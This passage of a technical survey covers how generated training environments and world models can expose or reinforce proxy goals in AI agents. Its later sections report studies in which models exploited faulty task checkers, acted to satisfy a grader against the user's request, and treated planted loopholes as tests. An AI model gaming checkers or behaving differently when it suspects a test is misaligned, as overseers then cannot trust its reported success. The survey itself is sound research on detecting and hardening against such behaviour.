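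The best possible success rate is hard to know. COvolve could estimate it by writing a new policy for every candidate environment, not just the one it keeps, and comparing that policy with the mix. This would multiply the work of writing policies by the number of candidates, and the estimate would be only as good as the policy writer. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that PAIRED stops working if the second agent, which supplies the comparison, stops improving. If the language model couldn't solve a new maze, the estimated regret would be 0 and the search would discard the maze as if it were impossible. The helper functions avoid this problem because they can prove that a route exists even when no policy finds it. The hand-written rules may therefore be the better choice for mazes, while regret is more useful in traffic, where no simple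 program can determine what is possible.

Other systems use a milder form of feedback. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds batches of three-dimensional scenes and revises its own methods after each batch, based on how well another agent learned in them. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained in fixed environments. *Eurekaverse* had earlier found the same with obstacle courses for a walking robot.

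### Looking for the proxy in the code

COvolve's policies are programs, so a person can read the code to look for the feature that a policy follows. Sygkounas and colleagues don't test whether reading the code exposes proxy goals, but work on the video game Pong suggests that it can.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on named objects and their positions, then converted each trained network into a decision tree. The tree for Pong largely ignored the ball and moved the agent's paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle. The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so the height of its paddle has a correlation above 99% with the height of the ball, and staying level with the opponent works as a proxy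 for getting to the ball.

Ordinary neural networks had the same weakness. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, so the networks seemed to be playing for the right reasons. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the scores of both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Agents retrained without the opponent in the list of objects could play whether or not it was visible. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) found a similar dependence on the opponent's paddle in a policy written as equations.

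An invisible opponent is an imperfect test for a proxy goal, because it removes information the agent was using. A second version of the game is closer to a distinguishing level. The opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its position no longer shows where the ball is going. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used this version to test a correction. They had converted a Pong agent into a short Python program, in which one of six conditions used the height of the opponent's paddle. They replaced that height with the height of the ball. Without retraining, the edited program played the original game as well as before and no longer failed when the opponent stood still.

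A search that varied only the speed and angle of the ball would never have found this proxy, because the opponent would have followed the ball in every level. Reading the program revealed what to vary. COvolve's environment writer already receives the policies' code, so it could in principle identify a suspicious condition automatically and write an environment in which that condition fails.

There are two reasons to expect less from this in COvolve than in Pong. The first is that COvolve's policies are longer. Kohler and colleagues' programs came from trees with at most 64 nodes, and 19 machine learning practitioners rated them easier to understand than three alternatives. Sygkounas and colleagues describe their final policies as too extensive to analyse line by line, and summarise them instead. The maze planner may still be easy to check for a wrong goal, because the target of its route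 search has to appear somewhere in the code. The driving policy has no single target. It combines rules for traffic lights, pedestrians, parked cars and overtaking, and any of their thresholds could hide a bad shortcut.

The other reason is that COvolve tells the policy writer the goal. The maze prompt states that the agent must reach the goal tile and gives the number that identifies it, whereas an agent in CoinRun had to infer from rewards alone that the coin mattered. A language model that knows the goal is less likely to write a policy that runs to the corner, so COvolve may avoid many proxy goals before its search begins. The model could still write shortcuts, because COvolve keeps whichever version of a policy succeeds most often in the newest environment, whatever feature that version relies on.

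## Learned world models as sources of levels: Imagined Autocurricula and Genie

DiCode and COvolve run on programmed engines, so someone has to be able to write the world's rules as code. For a busy street or a kitchen, there is plenty of video but no such program. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the next image from the last few images and the agent's action. A second network usually predicts the reward and whether the episode is over. Feeding each predicted image back as part of the input for the next prediction lets an agent play inside the predictions as it would play a game.

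In a programmed game, the reward is code that a person can read and correct. A world model instead learns to predict the reward from the same recordings it learns the images from, and its predictions can be wrong in levels that look different from the recorded ones.

### Training inside recordings

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) applied level search to a world model. They used seven games from Procgen, a collection that includes CoinRun and builds its levels from random seeds. For each game, they recorded 1 million steps across 200 levels. A third of the steps came from fully trained agents, a third from agents about half as good, and a third from random button presses. The new agent then trained only on the world model's predictions and did not play the real game until the final test.

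Their simulator is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, it receives a recorded image with added noise, plus the four preceding images and actions, and learns to remove the noise. To predict a new image, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in five passes. A second network, with a memory of the episode so far, predicts rewards and endings. Its ten output heads make separate predictions, and the agent receives the average. Both networks took about 10 hours to train on one graphics card, and Güzel and colleagues then froze them.

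A level in this system is a starting point from the recordings and a length between 5 and 22 steps. Half the time, the method tries a random starting point and length, scores the result and updates a store of up to 2,500 entries. Otherwise, prioritized level replay chooses an entry from the store and the agent trains on it. Each entry is a small generator of levels, because the diffusion model starts from fresh noise every time and can draw different terrain beyond the edge of the first image.

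The score adds up the positive errors $\delta_k$ in the agent's own predictions of its return:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\max(0,\delta_k)$$

It closely resembles positive value loss, but discards each negative error before summing the rest. The table shows the average return on unseen levels of the real games. Its first column gives the best result among six methods that learn from the same recordings without a world model.

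| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random starts and lengths | Imagined Autocurricula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Judging by their scores, at 10 points per coin, the agents finished about 62% of the CoinRun levels. The best older method, which imitates the recorded actions, finished 53%.

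More surprisingly, the world model on its own hardly helped (middle column), and in two games it did slightly worse than the best older method. When every episode was fixed at 15 steps, scores on Jumper (3.71) and Maze (3.92) were even lower, below those of plain imitation. Nearly all the gain came from choosing where each episode started and how long it continued.

Level replay did much better here than in Kinetix, where it had no significant advantage over random levels. This is probably because most of these games give a reward only when the episode ends, so a random clip of at most 22 steps will often contain no reward. Scoring clips by better-than-predicted outcomes leads the agent to the ones that contain rewards. In CoinRun, the search also began to favour longer episodes after about 4 million steps, which Güzel and colleagues interpret as a curriculum of rising difficulty.

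The averages come from three training runs per method. On CoinRun the standard deviations are 0.14 for the new method and 0.31 for imitation, so the gap of 0.89 is probably real, but three runs are few. Adding more would be slow, because each run took about four days for 5 million steps. That is roughly 14 steps per second, while Kinetix reached hundreds of thousands. At 14 steps per second, it would take too long to try out thousands of new levels between updates, as sampling for learnability does.

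The score is also poorly suited to finding proxy goals. Suppose an agent has learned to run right, and its predicted return rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.9 as it nears the end of a level. If the coin is there, the final reward is 1 and the three errors are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the coin is elsewhere, the reward is 0 and the last error is −0.9. Leaving out the discounting ($\gamma = \lambda = 1$), the two levels compare as follows:

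| Level | True regret | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 0 | (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.23 |
| Coin elsewhere, agent runs past it | 1 | (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13 |

The large negative error is the only sign of a wrong goal, and the formula discards it. The search would select the level in which the agent has nothing to learn. This calculation assumes that the reward is correct in both levels.

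### Two rules that fit every recording

In standard CoinRun, the coin is against the right-hand wall in every level, including all 200 recorded levels. At least two reward rules therefore fit the recordings perfectly, one that rewards touching the coin and one that rewards reaching the end of the level.

| Event | In the recordings? | True reward | Coin rule | End rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the coin at the end | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
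| Agent dies on the way | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent touches a coin halfway | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent reaches the end, no coin there | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training pushes the reward predictor to get the first two rows right but does not determine its predictions for the other two, even with a billion recorded steps of the same kind. Which rule or mixture of rules the network ends up with depends on what it learns most easily. The same ambiguity led CoinRun agents to pursue the wrong goal, and here it also affects the network that assigns the rewards.

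Suppose the predictor has learned the end rule, which is the kind of faulty reward that Abdel Sadek and colleagues warned about. If a search somehow produced a level with the coin halfway along, a coin-seeking agent would appear to have high regret there, so the search would keep the level and train the agent to run right.

Predicted endings have the same weakness. The real game ends when the agent touches the coin. If the second network has learned to associate endings with the wall instead, the imagined episode continues after the agent touches a coin placed halfway through the level, and even a coin-seeking agent learns to keep running.

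The recordings may contain a little evidence against the end rule. A clumsy agent can bump into the wall above the coin just before landing on the coin. The images of the bump have a reward of 0, which is evidence against "touch the wall" but not against "stand on the ground next to the wall".

Disagreement among the ten output heads might show that the recordings don't determine which rule is correct. If seven heads learned the end rule and three the coin rule, the average reward would be 0.7 at an end without a coin and 0.3 at a coin halfway. The agent would still learn to run right, but a person who noticed the split could label a few such images. Güzel and colleagues added the heads to measure uncertainty, though the agent trains only on their mean. The heads also share most of their network and learn from the same data, so all ten could learn the same wrong rule and show no disagreement.

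In the published system this conflict probably never arises, because the coin is always beside the wall. Every episode starts from a recorded image, and no recorded image shows a coin halfway through the level. When new ground scrolls into view, the diffusion model draws it as in the recordings. An experimenter could paint a coin into a starting image, but the diffusion model receives only the last four images. Once the coin has been off the screen for more than four images, the input contains no trace of it, and an agent that turns back may find bare ground.

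The test can't reveal the problem either, because the unseen CoinRun levels also have the coin at the end. An agent that only runs to the right would score as well as one that seeks the coin, so the 62% measures how often the agent gets past the obstacles.

Better recordings would help more than a better search. Moving the coin in 2% of levels, which helped Langosco and colleagues' agents so much, would mean changing four of the 200 recorded levels. Recordings of an agent with the wrong goal would be especially useful, because they would supply examples for the last row of the table whenever the agent missed the coin and reached the wall without a reward, and for the third row whenever it touched the coin by accident. We don't know whether four levels are enough to teach a reward predictor the difference, but testing this would take few resources.

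### Wrong physics and wrong rewards

A world model can also be wrong about what happens. In a maze, it might let the agent pass through a wall, and an agent trained there will learn to use the gap. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it precisely. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true physics $\mathcal T$, and $J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the learned physics $\hat{\mathcal T}$, with the same reward function in both. The learned physics is exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the wrong order:

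$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi)$$

Reward hacking is defined the same way, but with two reward functions instead of two versions of the physics. The CoinRun problem is of this kind, because the predicted images can be entirely correct while the rule for ending an episode ranks an agent that just runs above one that seeks the coin.

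The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable if the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, unless both versions of the physics rank the policies in the same order or one of them rates every policy the same. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't necessarily help. For any such list, apart from degenerate cases, there is an imperfect reward function that never reverses the order of two policies, but a counterexample shows that the same conditions don't guarantee this for imperfect physics. The paper also proves that any case of exploitation can be redescribed as reward hacking, but not the other way round. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and every available policy presses buttons without regard to the situation, a wrong reward function can change the ranking of policies but an error in the physics can't.

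The remaining option is to plan within a safe horizon, a number of steps over which the reversals stay below a chosen tolerance. Imagined episodes of 5 to 22 steps fit this advice. But a short horizon does not protect against a wrong reward, because an agent that starts next to the wall can collect that reward in one step.

An experimenter with access to the real game can tell the two faults apart by replaying an agent's imagined actions there, with the same random events where possible. The physics was wrong if the images diverge, and the reward was wrong if the images agree but the rewards differ. An agent that relies on an imagined gap in a wall bumps into the real wall, so ordinary testing exposes the physics fault quickly. An agent trained on the end rule does well in every ordinary level and fails only when the coin has moved, as in goal misgeneralization.

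In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) tried to correct a world model's faulty physics by comparing pairs of imagined clips. A labeller picks the more realistic clip in each pair, and training makes that clip more likely under the model. The method concentrates on situations where several copies of the model disagree, since disagreement suggests thin data, where errors tend to occur. Each copy had learned from 500 recorded moves in a maze. In 10 × 10-tile mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. In 20 × 20-tile mazes, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%.

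Small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a model with 87.6% accuracy would get through 5 steps without an error 52% of the time, and through 22 steps 5% of the time. At 97.2% accuracy, the figures are 87% and 54%.

The experiment is still some way from practical use. A program that knew the true maze, rather than human labellers, supplied the answers. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not check whether agents stopped going through walls. A model that learned the physics from comparisons alone needed about a million of them to match one that learned from 1,000 ordinary recorded moves.

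Their choice of question matters for proxy goals. They describe two clips that end at the goal, one after 7 steps along the corridors and the other after 3 steps through a wall. A person asked which agent did better at the task might choose the second and so reinforce the error, but would choose the first if asked which clip is more realistic. When the coin is misplaced, an agent running to an empty wall looks perfectly realistic, so only a question about the task can reveal that the reward is wrong. Asking people only about realism would therefore leave the end rule unchanged.

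In experiments from 2026, agents also collected false rewards. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a general-purpose vision-language model to detect when an agent had completed its task. In a nut-assembly task, the model repeatedly reported success too early, and the agent's predicted reward rose during training while its true success rate stayed at zero. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) found a similar fault when training the world model itself. Two general-purpose scoring models gave high scores to generated videos in which the robot failed its task. The proposed remedy includes gates that prevent high scores for appearance from making up for a failed task.

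These judges made mistakes on the tasks they were used for, so comparing their verdicts with the true outcomes revealed the errors. A CoinRun predictor with the end rule would pass the same comparison on every ordinary level. The 2026 results therefore show that agents exploit learned rewards, but not how often a reward predictor learns a proxy that fits all its data.

### Worlds made from text: the Genie models

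A designer could avoid some of these problems by describing the level in words and leaving the reward to a judge that can already recognize a coin. Google DeepMind's Genie models, which are world models trained on much broader data than one game, can build a world from a description or a picture. Google DeepMind (2024) already named training agents in a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds" as an aim when it presented Genie 2.

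Genie 3 followed in 2025. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS keynote *Genie 3*, it runs in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes. It also accepts "promptable world events", text instructions that change the world while someone is exploring it.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports the main test of an agent in these worlds. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is built on Google's Gemini language model. It sees the screen, receives an instruction in words, and controls a keyboard and mouse. It learned from recordings of people playing commercial video games, then from reinforcement learning on tasks with programmed success checks. Without any training in Genie 3, it could navigate to named places in various photorealistic landscapes and city scenes. This first test was qualitative, with no success rates.

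The team then let the agent practise in the generated worlds, using three components based on Gemini. The first proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current situation, the second, the agent, attempts them, and the third scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted these instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. The agent trains on its own scored attempts. According to Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of SIMA 2, this lets it learn in new worlds without further human play.

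The agent practised in urban worlds generated by Genie 3, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The SIMA Team then tested it in natural landscapes, where it had not practised, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom, and it beat the original agent on most of them. The team calls this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model.

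Because the same kind of judge scored both the practice and the test, scores would also rise if the agent had learned to satisfy the judge rather than do the tasks. A separate experiment in the survival game ASKA gives some reassurance. The agent went from passing less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to passing all of them, again according to Gemini. In a second run, Gemini also proposed the tasks. When the researchers then instructed the trained agent by hand, it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original agent. The game engine determined whether the shelter stood. The Genie 3 results have no such outside check, because a generated world has no internal record of where the mushroom is.

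Judging errors do the most harm in levels where the agent usually fails. Suppose a judge recognises every success but also passes 5% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 500 of 1,000 attempts, about 25 of the 525 passes are false. If it succeeds in only 10, about 50 of the 60 passes are false. An agent with a proxy goal may fail almost every time in a distinguishing level, so most of what it learns there could come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge errs most often when the agent stops near something that resembles the target, those mistakes will reinforce the proxy goal.

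Still, this kind of judge should be less likely than the reward predictor in CoinRun to confuse "collect the coin" with "reach the end", because Gemini has learned about coins from far more than 200 levels and the instruction names the target. The agent also receives the instruction, so it has to infer less about its goal.

### Genie 4

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next model on 27 October 2026, which has sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Subscribers to the Google AI Ultra plan can now use it, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026), published on 18 November. Developers can also use it through the Gemini API, according to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, so a program could request worlds automatically.

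Users can describe landscapes and events, add characters, move the camera or change the weather while the simulation runs. But the model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. Visual details can drift, and objects may not stay in place while out of view. Google DeepMind warns that both problems get worse as the simulation continues, after several complex edits, and when the user moves around the scene. Interactions between several independent agents remain difficult.

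A level with a moved coin tests whether the agent runs past the coin, so the coin has to stay in place while the agent passes it and perhaps comes back. If the coin vanishes, the true goal becomes unreachable and the level no longer counts against an agent that pursues the proxy. A minute is long compared with 22 steps of CoinRun, but short for a task that requires exploring a building and returning.

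For agents, the page mostly describes plans rather than results. It lists worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as a future application. In an early robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. Google DeepMind gives no success rates for this experiment, which shows simulated steps following a written plan, not a robot learning to choose the steps itself. The published measurements of agents trained in Genie worlds are still those from Genie 3.

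### How far each level space reaches

| | Imagined Autocurricula | SIMA 2 in Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a new world | A recorded image from one of 200 levels | A text description or a picture |
| How the system chooses what to practise | By errors in the agent's predictions | Gemini can propose tasks in worlds the researchers created |
| Source of the reward | A network trained on recorded rewards | Gemini, watching a video |
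| Final test | The real game, with its own reward | Other generated worlds, scored by Gemini |
| Coin halfway through a level | Only if someone recorded or painted one | Possible with a suitable description |

Imagined levels start from recorded images, so their coverage depends on what was recorded. The diffusion model can vary what lies beyond the first image, and Güzel and colleagues argue that this gives the agent a richer range of situations than the recordings do. Their gains on unseen levels support this for layouts. But the coin's position never varies in the recordings, and there is no reason to expect a network that imitates them to place it anywhere else.

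Text gives far wider coverage in principle. SIMA Team connect Genie to the idea of a search space that includes every possible environment. A designer can ask for a coin on a ledge halfway along, or for a candy store with the lollipop on the floor behind the door. In practice, a person or a language model must still think of varying the coin's position, as with the choice of edits in the mouse mazes, though nobody has to know that the agent runs right. A language model could easily write hundreds of such variations, and some would distinguish between goals that the designer had never thought to compare.

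Descriptions can also create new proxies. A prompt that mentions a red mushroom will probably produce a conspicuous one, since the model tends to feature what the prompt names. An agent trained in such worlds could learn to approach whatever stands out. Tests in the natural landscapes would not reveal this if the mushroom stood out there too. A better test would put a large red toy in the foreground and a small mushroom among the trees.

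Ideally, the experimenter would change one thing and keep the rest the same, as in the single-factor tests suggested for the football agent. Promptable events seem suited to this, and the Genie 3 keynote presents them as a way to model counterfactuals. But a new prompt can alter more than the object it mentions, and Genie 4's details drift after complex edits. So the experimenter would have to generate each pair of worlds several times and check that the agent's choice depends on the mushroom and not on some accidental change in the path.

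Güzel and colleagues hope to apply their search to larger world models of this kind. SIMA 2's task proposer already looks for weak skills and can concentrate on tasks where the agent is likely to improve, but neither criterion is regret. As in DiCode, selecting tasks for progress could exclude those in which the agent keeps pursuing the wrong goal. A regret-based search over prompts would need a second agent or a person to show that each task is possible, and a judge that is reliable in unusual scenes.

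*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists both weaknesses of learned worlds among the open problems: errors compound over long episodes, and agents exploit blind spots when the model also supplies the reward. It recommends continually correcting the model with evidence from the real environment. This is easy where a real simulator exists. DreamTest, for instance, checks its world model's predictions in the simulator, so a wrong prediction wastes some computing time but doesn't teach the agent anything false. Where only recordings exist, people would have to inspect the levels in which reward predictions disagree and record a few coins in unusual places.

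## Generated tasks for language-model agents, faulty checkers and reward-seeking

Language-model agents mostly train in ordinary software, such as an airline's booking system or a computer's command line. A database keeps its records until somebody changes them, so objects don't drift or vanish as they can in Genie 4. A program usually computes the reward. Because the agent acts by writing text and calling software tools, the number of possible levels is enormous, and language models now write many of them.

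### Tools, an instruction and a checker

A level here consists of tools or files, an instruction, and a checker that decides whether the agent completed the task. In an airline task, the files are a database, and the tools let the agent look up, change or cancel bookings in it. The instruction comes from a simulated customer who, for example, wants a refund. Afterwards, the checker can compare the database with the one a correct solution would have produced.

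The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) describes two ways to generate such environments automatically. Symbolic synthesis writes the environment as code or other explicit rules, with explicit criteria for success. Early symbolic methods started from existing tasks, later ones used real-world material, and recent ones increasingly build environments from scratch. Neural synthesis, which includes Genie, uses a world model that can work with pixels, words or an internal representation.

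The survey finds established ways to test whether a generated environment is correct, but much less work on measuring its diversity, complexity and realism. This gap matters for proxy goals because even a large set of correct tasks can't distinguish a proxy from the true goal if the feature that separates them never varies.

The usual training method has a blind spot too. Group relative policy optimization, which Li and colleagues present as an efficient choice for training agents, lets the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. With $r_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$, $\mu$ for the group's average reward, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation and $\delta$ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each attempt gets the value

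$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Training makes the actions in attempts with positive values more likely and those in attempts with negative values less likely. With rewards of 0 and 1, if two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The variance $\sigma^2$ of such rewards is $p(1-p)$, the learnability of the level as measured in that group. If all eight attempts fail, each gets 0 and the agent learns nothing. An agent that pursues a proxy goal and fails in every attempt therefore gets no correction, even if the search has found the right level.

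### How GRADUS composes its tasks

Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GRADUS to generate training tasks for one given environment, without any example tasks to start from. A language model first reads the environment's written policies, the code of its tools and the layout of its database. It then describes each action as a list of conditions and the outcomes that follow from them:

$$g(a) = \{r_{a,i} \Rightarrow q_{a,i}\}_{i=1}^{m_a}$$

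Here $a$ is an action such as cancelling a booking, $r_{a,i}$ is one of its $m_a$ conditions, and $q_{a,i}$ is what should happen when that condition holds. Under the rules for cancelling, the same request should lead to a refund or a refusal depending on how long ago the customer booked, which cabin they booked, and whether the travel insurance covers their reason.

The language model uses these descriptions to write blueprints, which fix the customer's aim and the intended outcomes but leave out names and booking numbers. A program randomly chooses how to extend each blueprint, and the model makes the extension or declines if the result would make no sense. An extension can add an independent request, repeat an action over several bookings, or add an action that changes the conditions for the next one. For example, a customer might try to cancel a flight after changing it in a way that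 affects whether the rules allow a cancellation. Finally, the model rewrites the customer's requests to add vague references, ambiguity or emotional pressure without changing the required actions.

GRADUS also records which combinations of policy and outcome its blueprints already contain, and its prompts steer the model towards the rare ones. In the airline and retail environments, the finished tasks covered 1.4 to 2.9 times as many of these combinations as tasks from other methods.

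The ledger should help against some proxy goals, although Ping and colleagues built it for a different purpose. Suppose an agent has learned to grant whatever a customer asks, which works nearly every time if most generated requests are legitimate. If the ledger also requires refusals, many levels will make granting the request wrong, and nobody has to suspect the habit beforehand. The ledger only helps with distinctions that appear in the written policies. An agent that treats customers differently according to their names would go unnoticed unless names happened to matter under those policies.

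### Why hard tasks disappear, and how to keep them

A generated task can be impossible, ambiguous or based on a booking that doesn't exist, so many systems keep only the tasks that a model solves straight away. But models make more mistakes in both writing and solving tasks that combine more rules, so this filter has the unintended effect of making the curriculum easier. Suppose a generator writes 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, and 90% of the easy ones pass but only 30% of the hard ones. That leaves 450 easy tasks and 150 hard ones, so the share of hard tasks falls from a half to a quarter.

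When a failure occurs, GRADUS investigates the cause. A language model finds suitable records in the database and turns a blueprint into a concrete task with a reference solution. A second agent, which can't see the reference solution or the hidden task description, then tries to help the simulated customer, making several attempts in parallel with feedback between them. A program replays the reference solution and the agent's actions from the same starting state, and accepts the task if both lead to the same outcome and the policy checks pass.

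If they don't match, a language model examines the evidence and decides whether the agent or the task is at fault. If it's the agent, the search for a solution continues. If it's the task, GRADUS rewrites the task and its reference but keeps what the task is meant to teach. The diagnosing model cannot approve anything itself. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of the tasks accepted in the first round, 75% of those recovered in the second, and 83% of those recovered in the third.

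Ping and colleagues used the tasks to train a language model with 30 billion parameters, first by imitation of the accepted solutions and then by reinforcement learning. They tested it on held-out tasks from τ²-Bench, which covers airline, retail and telecom customer service, and CAR-Bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant:

| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | τ²-Bench | CAR-Bench |
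|---|---|---|
| None with GRADUS | 59% | 47% |
| Imitation, tasks written by Qwen3-235B | 76% | 62% |
| Imitation, tasks written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 76% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, tasks written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% |

Most of the gain came from imitation. On CAR-Bench, the finished model did better than Claude Opus 4.5 itself, which averaged 72%. With the same task writer and amount of data, a smaller student reached 76% across both benchmarks with GRADUS and 59% with the best alternative.

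Repairing tasks raised success on telecom tasks further than extra attempts at each solution did alone. Success was 65% with no checks on the tasks, 71% when the solving agent could make several attempts with feedback, and 75% when GRADUS also repaired tasks.

The test tasks are new, but they use the same tools and policies as the training tasks. GRADUS therefore makes an agent more reliable in an environment with written rules. It is still unclear whether the agent has the goal of following those rules or has learned something else that produces the same behavior in that environment.

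### Checkers that accept work nobody did

Even a careful procedure lets some bad tasks through. Ping and colleagues also used GRADUS to write exams, keeping only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved in at most five of eight attempts. Two people audited the candidates and judged 87.5% of the airline tasks, all the retail tasks and 90.5% of the in-car tasks to be correct. Selecting tasks that a model often fails probably makes errors more common, since a model is also likely to fail a task whose reference solution is wrong.

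A checker that accepts bad work does more damage in training than one that rejects good work, because it can teach the agent to do the wrong thing. To measure how common this fault is, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They explicitly told three frontier models, which could not see the checkers' code, to earn full credit without doing the task. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), according to a language-model judge whose verdicts people audited. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

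These numbers are closer to a count of the ways to cheat found so far than to the rate at which agents cheat in ordinary use, since the models were trying to cheat. More attempts or stronger models would probably find others. Reinforcement learning can create pressure to find them without any instruction to cheat, because it makes whatever behavior earns reward more common.

A search for high regret would even rank tasks with faulty checkers above sound ones in some cases. Suppose an honest agent solves a hard task 30% of the time, while an agent that exploits the checker always gets full credit. A search that compares the two, as MADRID compares TiZero with its reference policies, estimates the regret as 0.7. For a sound task that the honest agent solves 60% of the time and a better agent always solves, the estimate is 0.4. The search therefore selects the faulty task over the sound one,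 and training on it makes the honest agent worse.

Zeng and colleagues also repaired checkers automatically. Their system first moves the checker into a separate workspace that the agent can't modify, and passes it only the files the agent was supposed to produce. Then one agent looks for ways to earn undeserved credit, and another changes the checker to prevent them. The system accepts a repair only if a review finds that it hasn't changed the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a new agent can solve the task from the original instruction. The attacking agent then starts again on the repaired version.

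Smaller models did the repairs, and stronger ones tested the result. For Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the success rates per attempt were:

| | Original tasks | Checker moved to a separate workspace | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Successful cheating, without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful cheating, with the checker's code in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

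The tests for honest solutions were necessary. When the team collected attacks in advance and repaired the checker once without those tests, only 83.0% of honest attempts passed, so the checker would penalize some agents for doing the task properly.

The last row is less reassuring, because an agent that understands how its checker works can still defeat many repaired checkers. The repairs therefore help most against agents that lack this knowledge, but a capable model may be able to guess much of it from experience with similar tasks.

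### Two ways to build distinguishing levels on purpose

If a designer doesn't want to wait for a search to find a distinguishing level, one option is to change a task's surface while keeping its logic. An agent that follows the logic should behave the same way, while one that relies on some accident of the wording should not. It also helps to do the reverse, keeping the wording and changing the fact that decides the outcome. Here is an invented set of airline tasks for an agent that may have learned to give a refund whenever a customer mentions insurance:

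| Version | What the customer writes | Insurance covers the reason | Correct outcome | What the suspected agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A polite request that mentions insurance | Yes | Refund | Refunds |
| New surface, same logic | An angry, vague request that doesn't mention insurance | Yes | Refund | Refuses |
| Same surface, new logic | The original request | No | Refusal | Refunds |

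The original task can't distinguish this agent from one that follows the policy, but either of the other two can. GRADUS can generate both kinds of change. It rewrites the customer's request without changing the required actions, and its list of conditions shows which fact to alter for a different outcome.

There is some evidence that surface changes matter in training. Removing the rewritten requests from training lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's success on CAR-Bench tasks with unclear requests from 60% to 46%. The drop could mean that the agent had come to depend on familiar phrasing. But the rewritten requests also give the agent practice in asking for clarification, so the drop could also reflect a missing skill rather than a wrong goal. A cleaner test would compare the same agent's success on pairs of tasks that differ only in wording.

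The other option is to plant a loophole in a task that an honest agent can still complete. A loophole is a way to earn credit without doing what the instruction asks. The designer knows where it is, so a program can record whether the agent uses it. This gives direct evidence of what the agent does when credit and the instruction conflict.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of such a conflict. The user asks for an odd number, but a block of data in the task indicates that the grader (their word for the checker) rewards even ones. They tested for this kind of behaviour in two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The models acted to satisfy the grader in 39–42% of attempts and wrote about the grader in their reasoning in 30–32%.

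A planted loophole has to look real, and capable models increasingly notice when it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues describe one attempt in which a model sided with the users because it believed that graders would reward that choice. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between user and grader as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. Both models did the right thing, but at least one did it for the wrong reason. Training against the planted loophole might encourage this behaviour, because the agent could learn to avoid only the loopholes it recognises as planted.

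### A proxy that no sound level exposes

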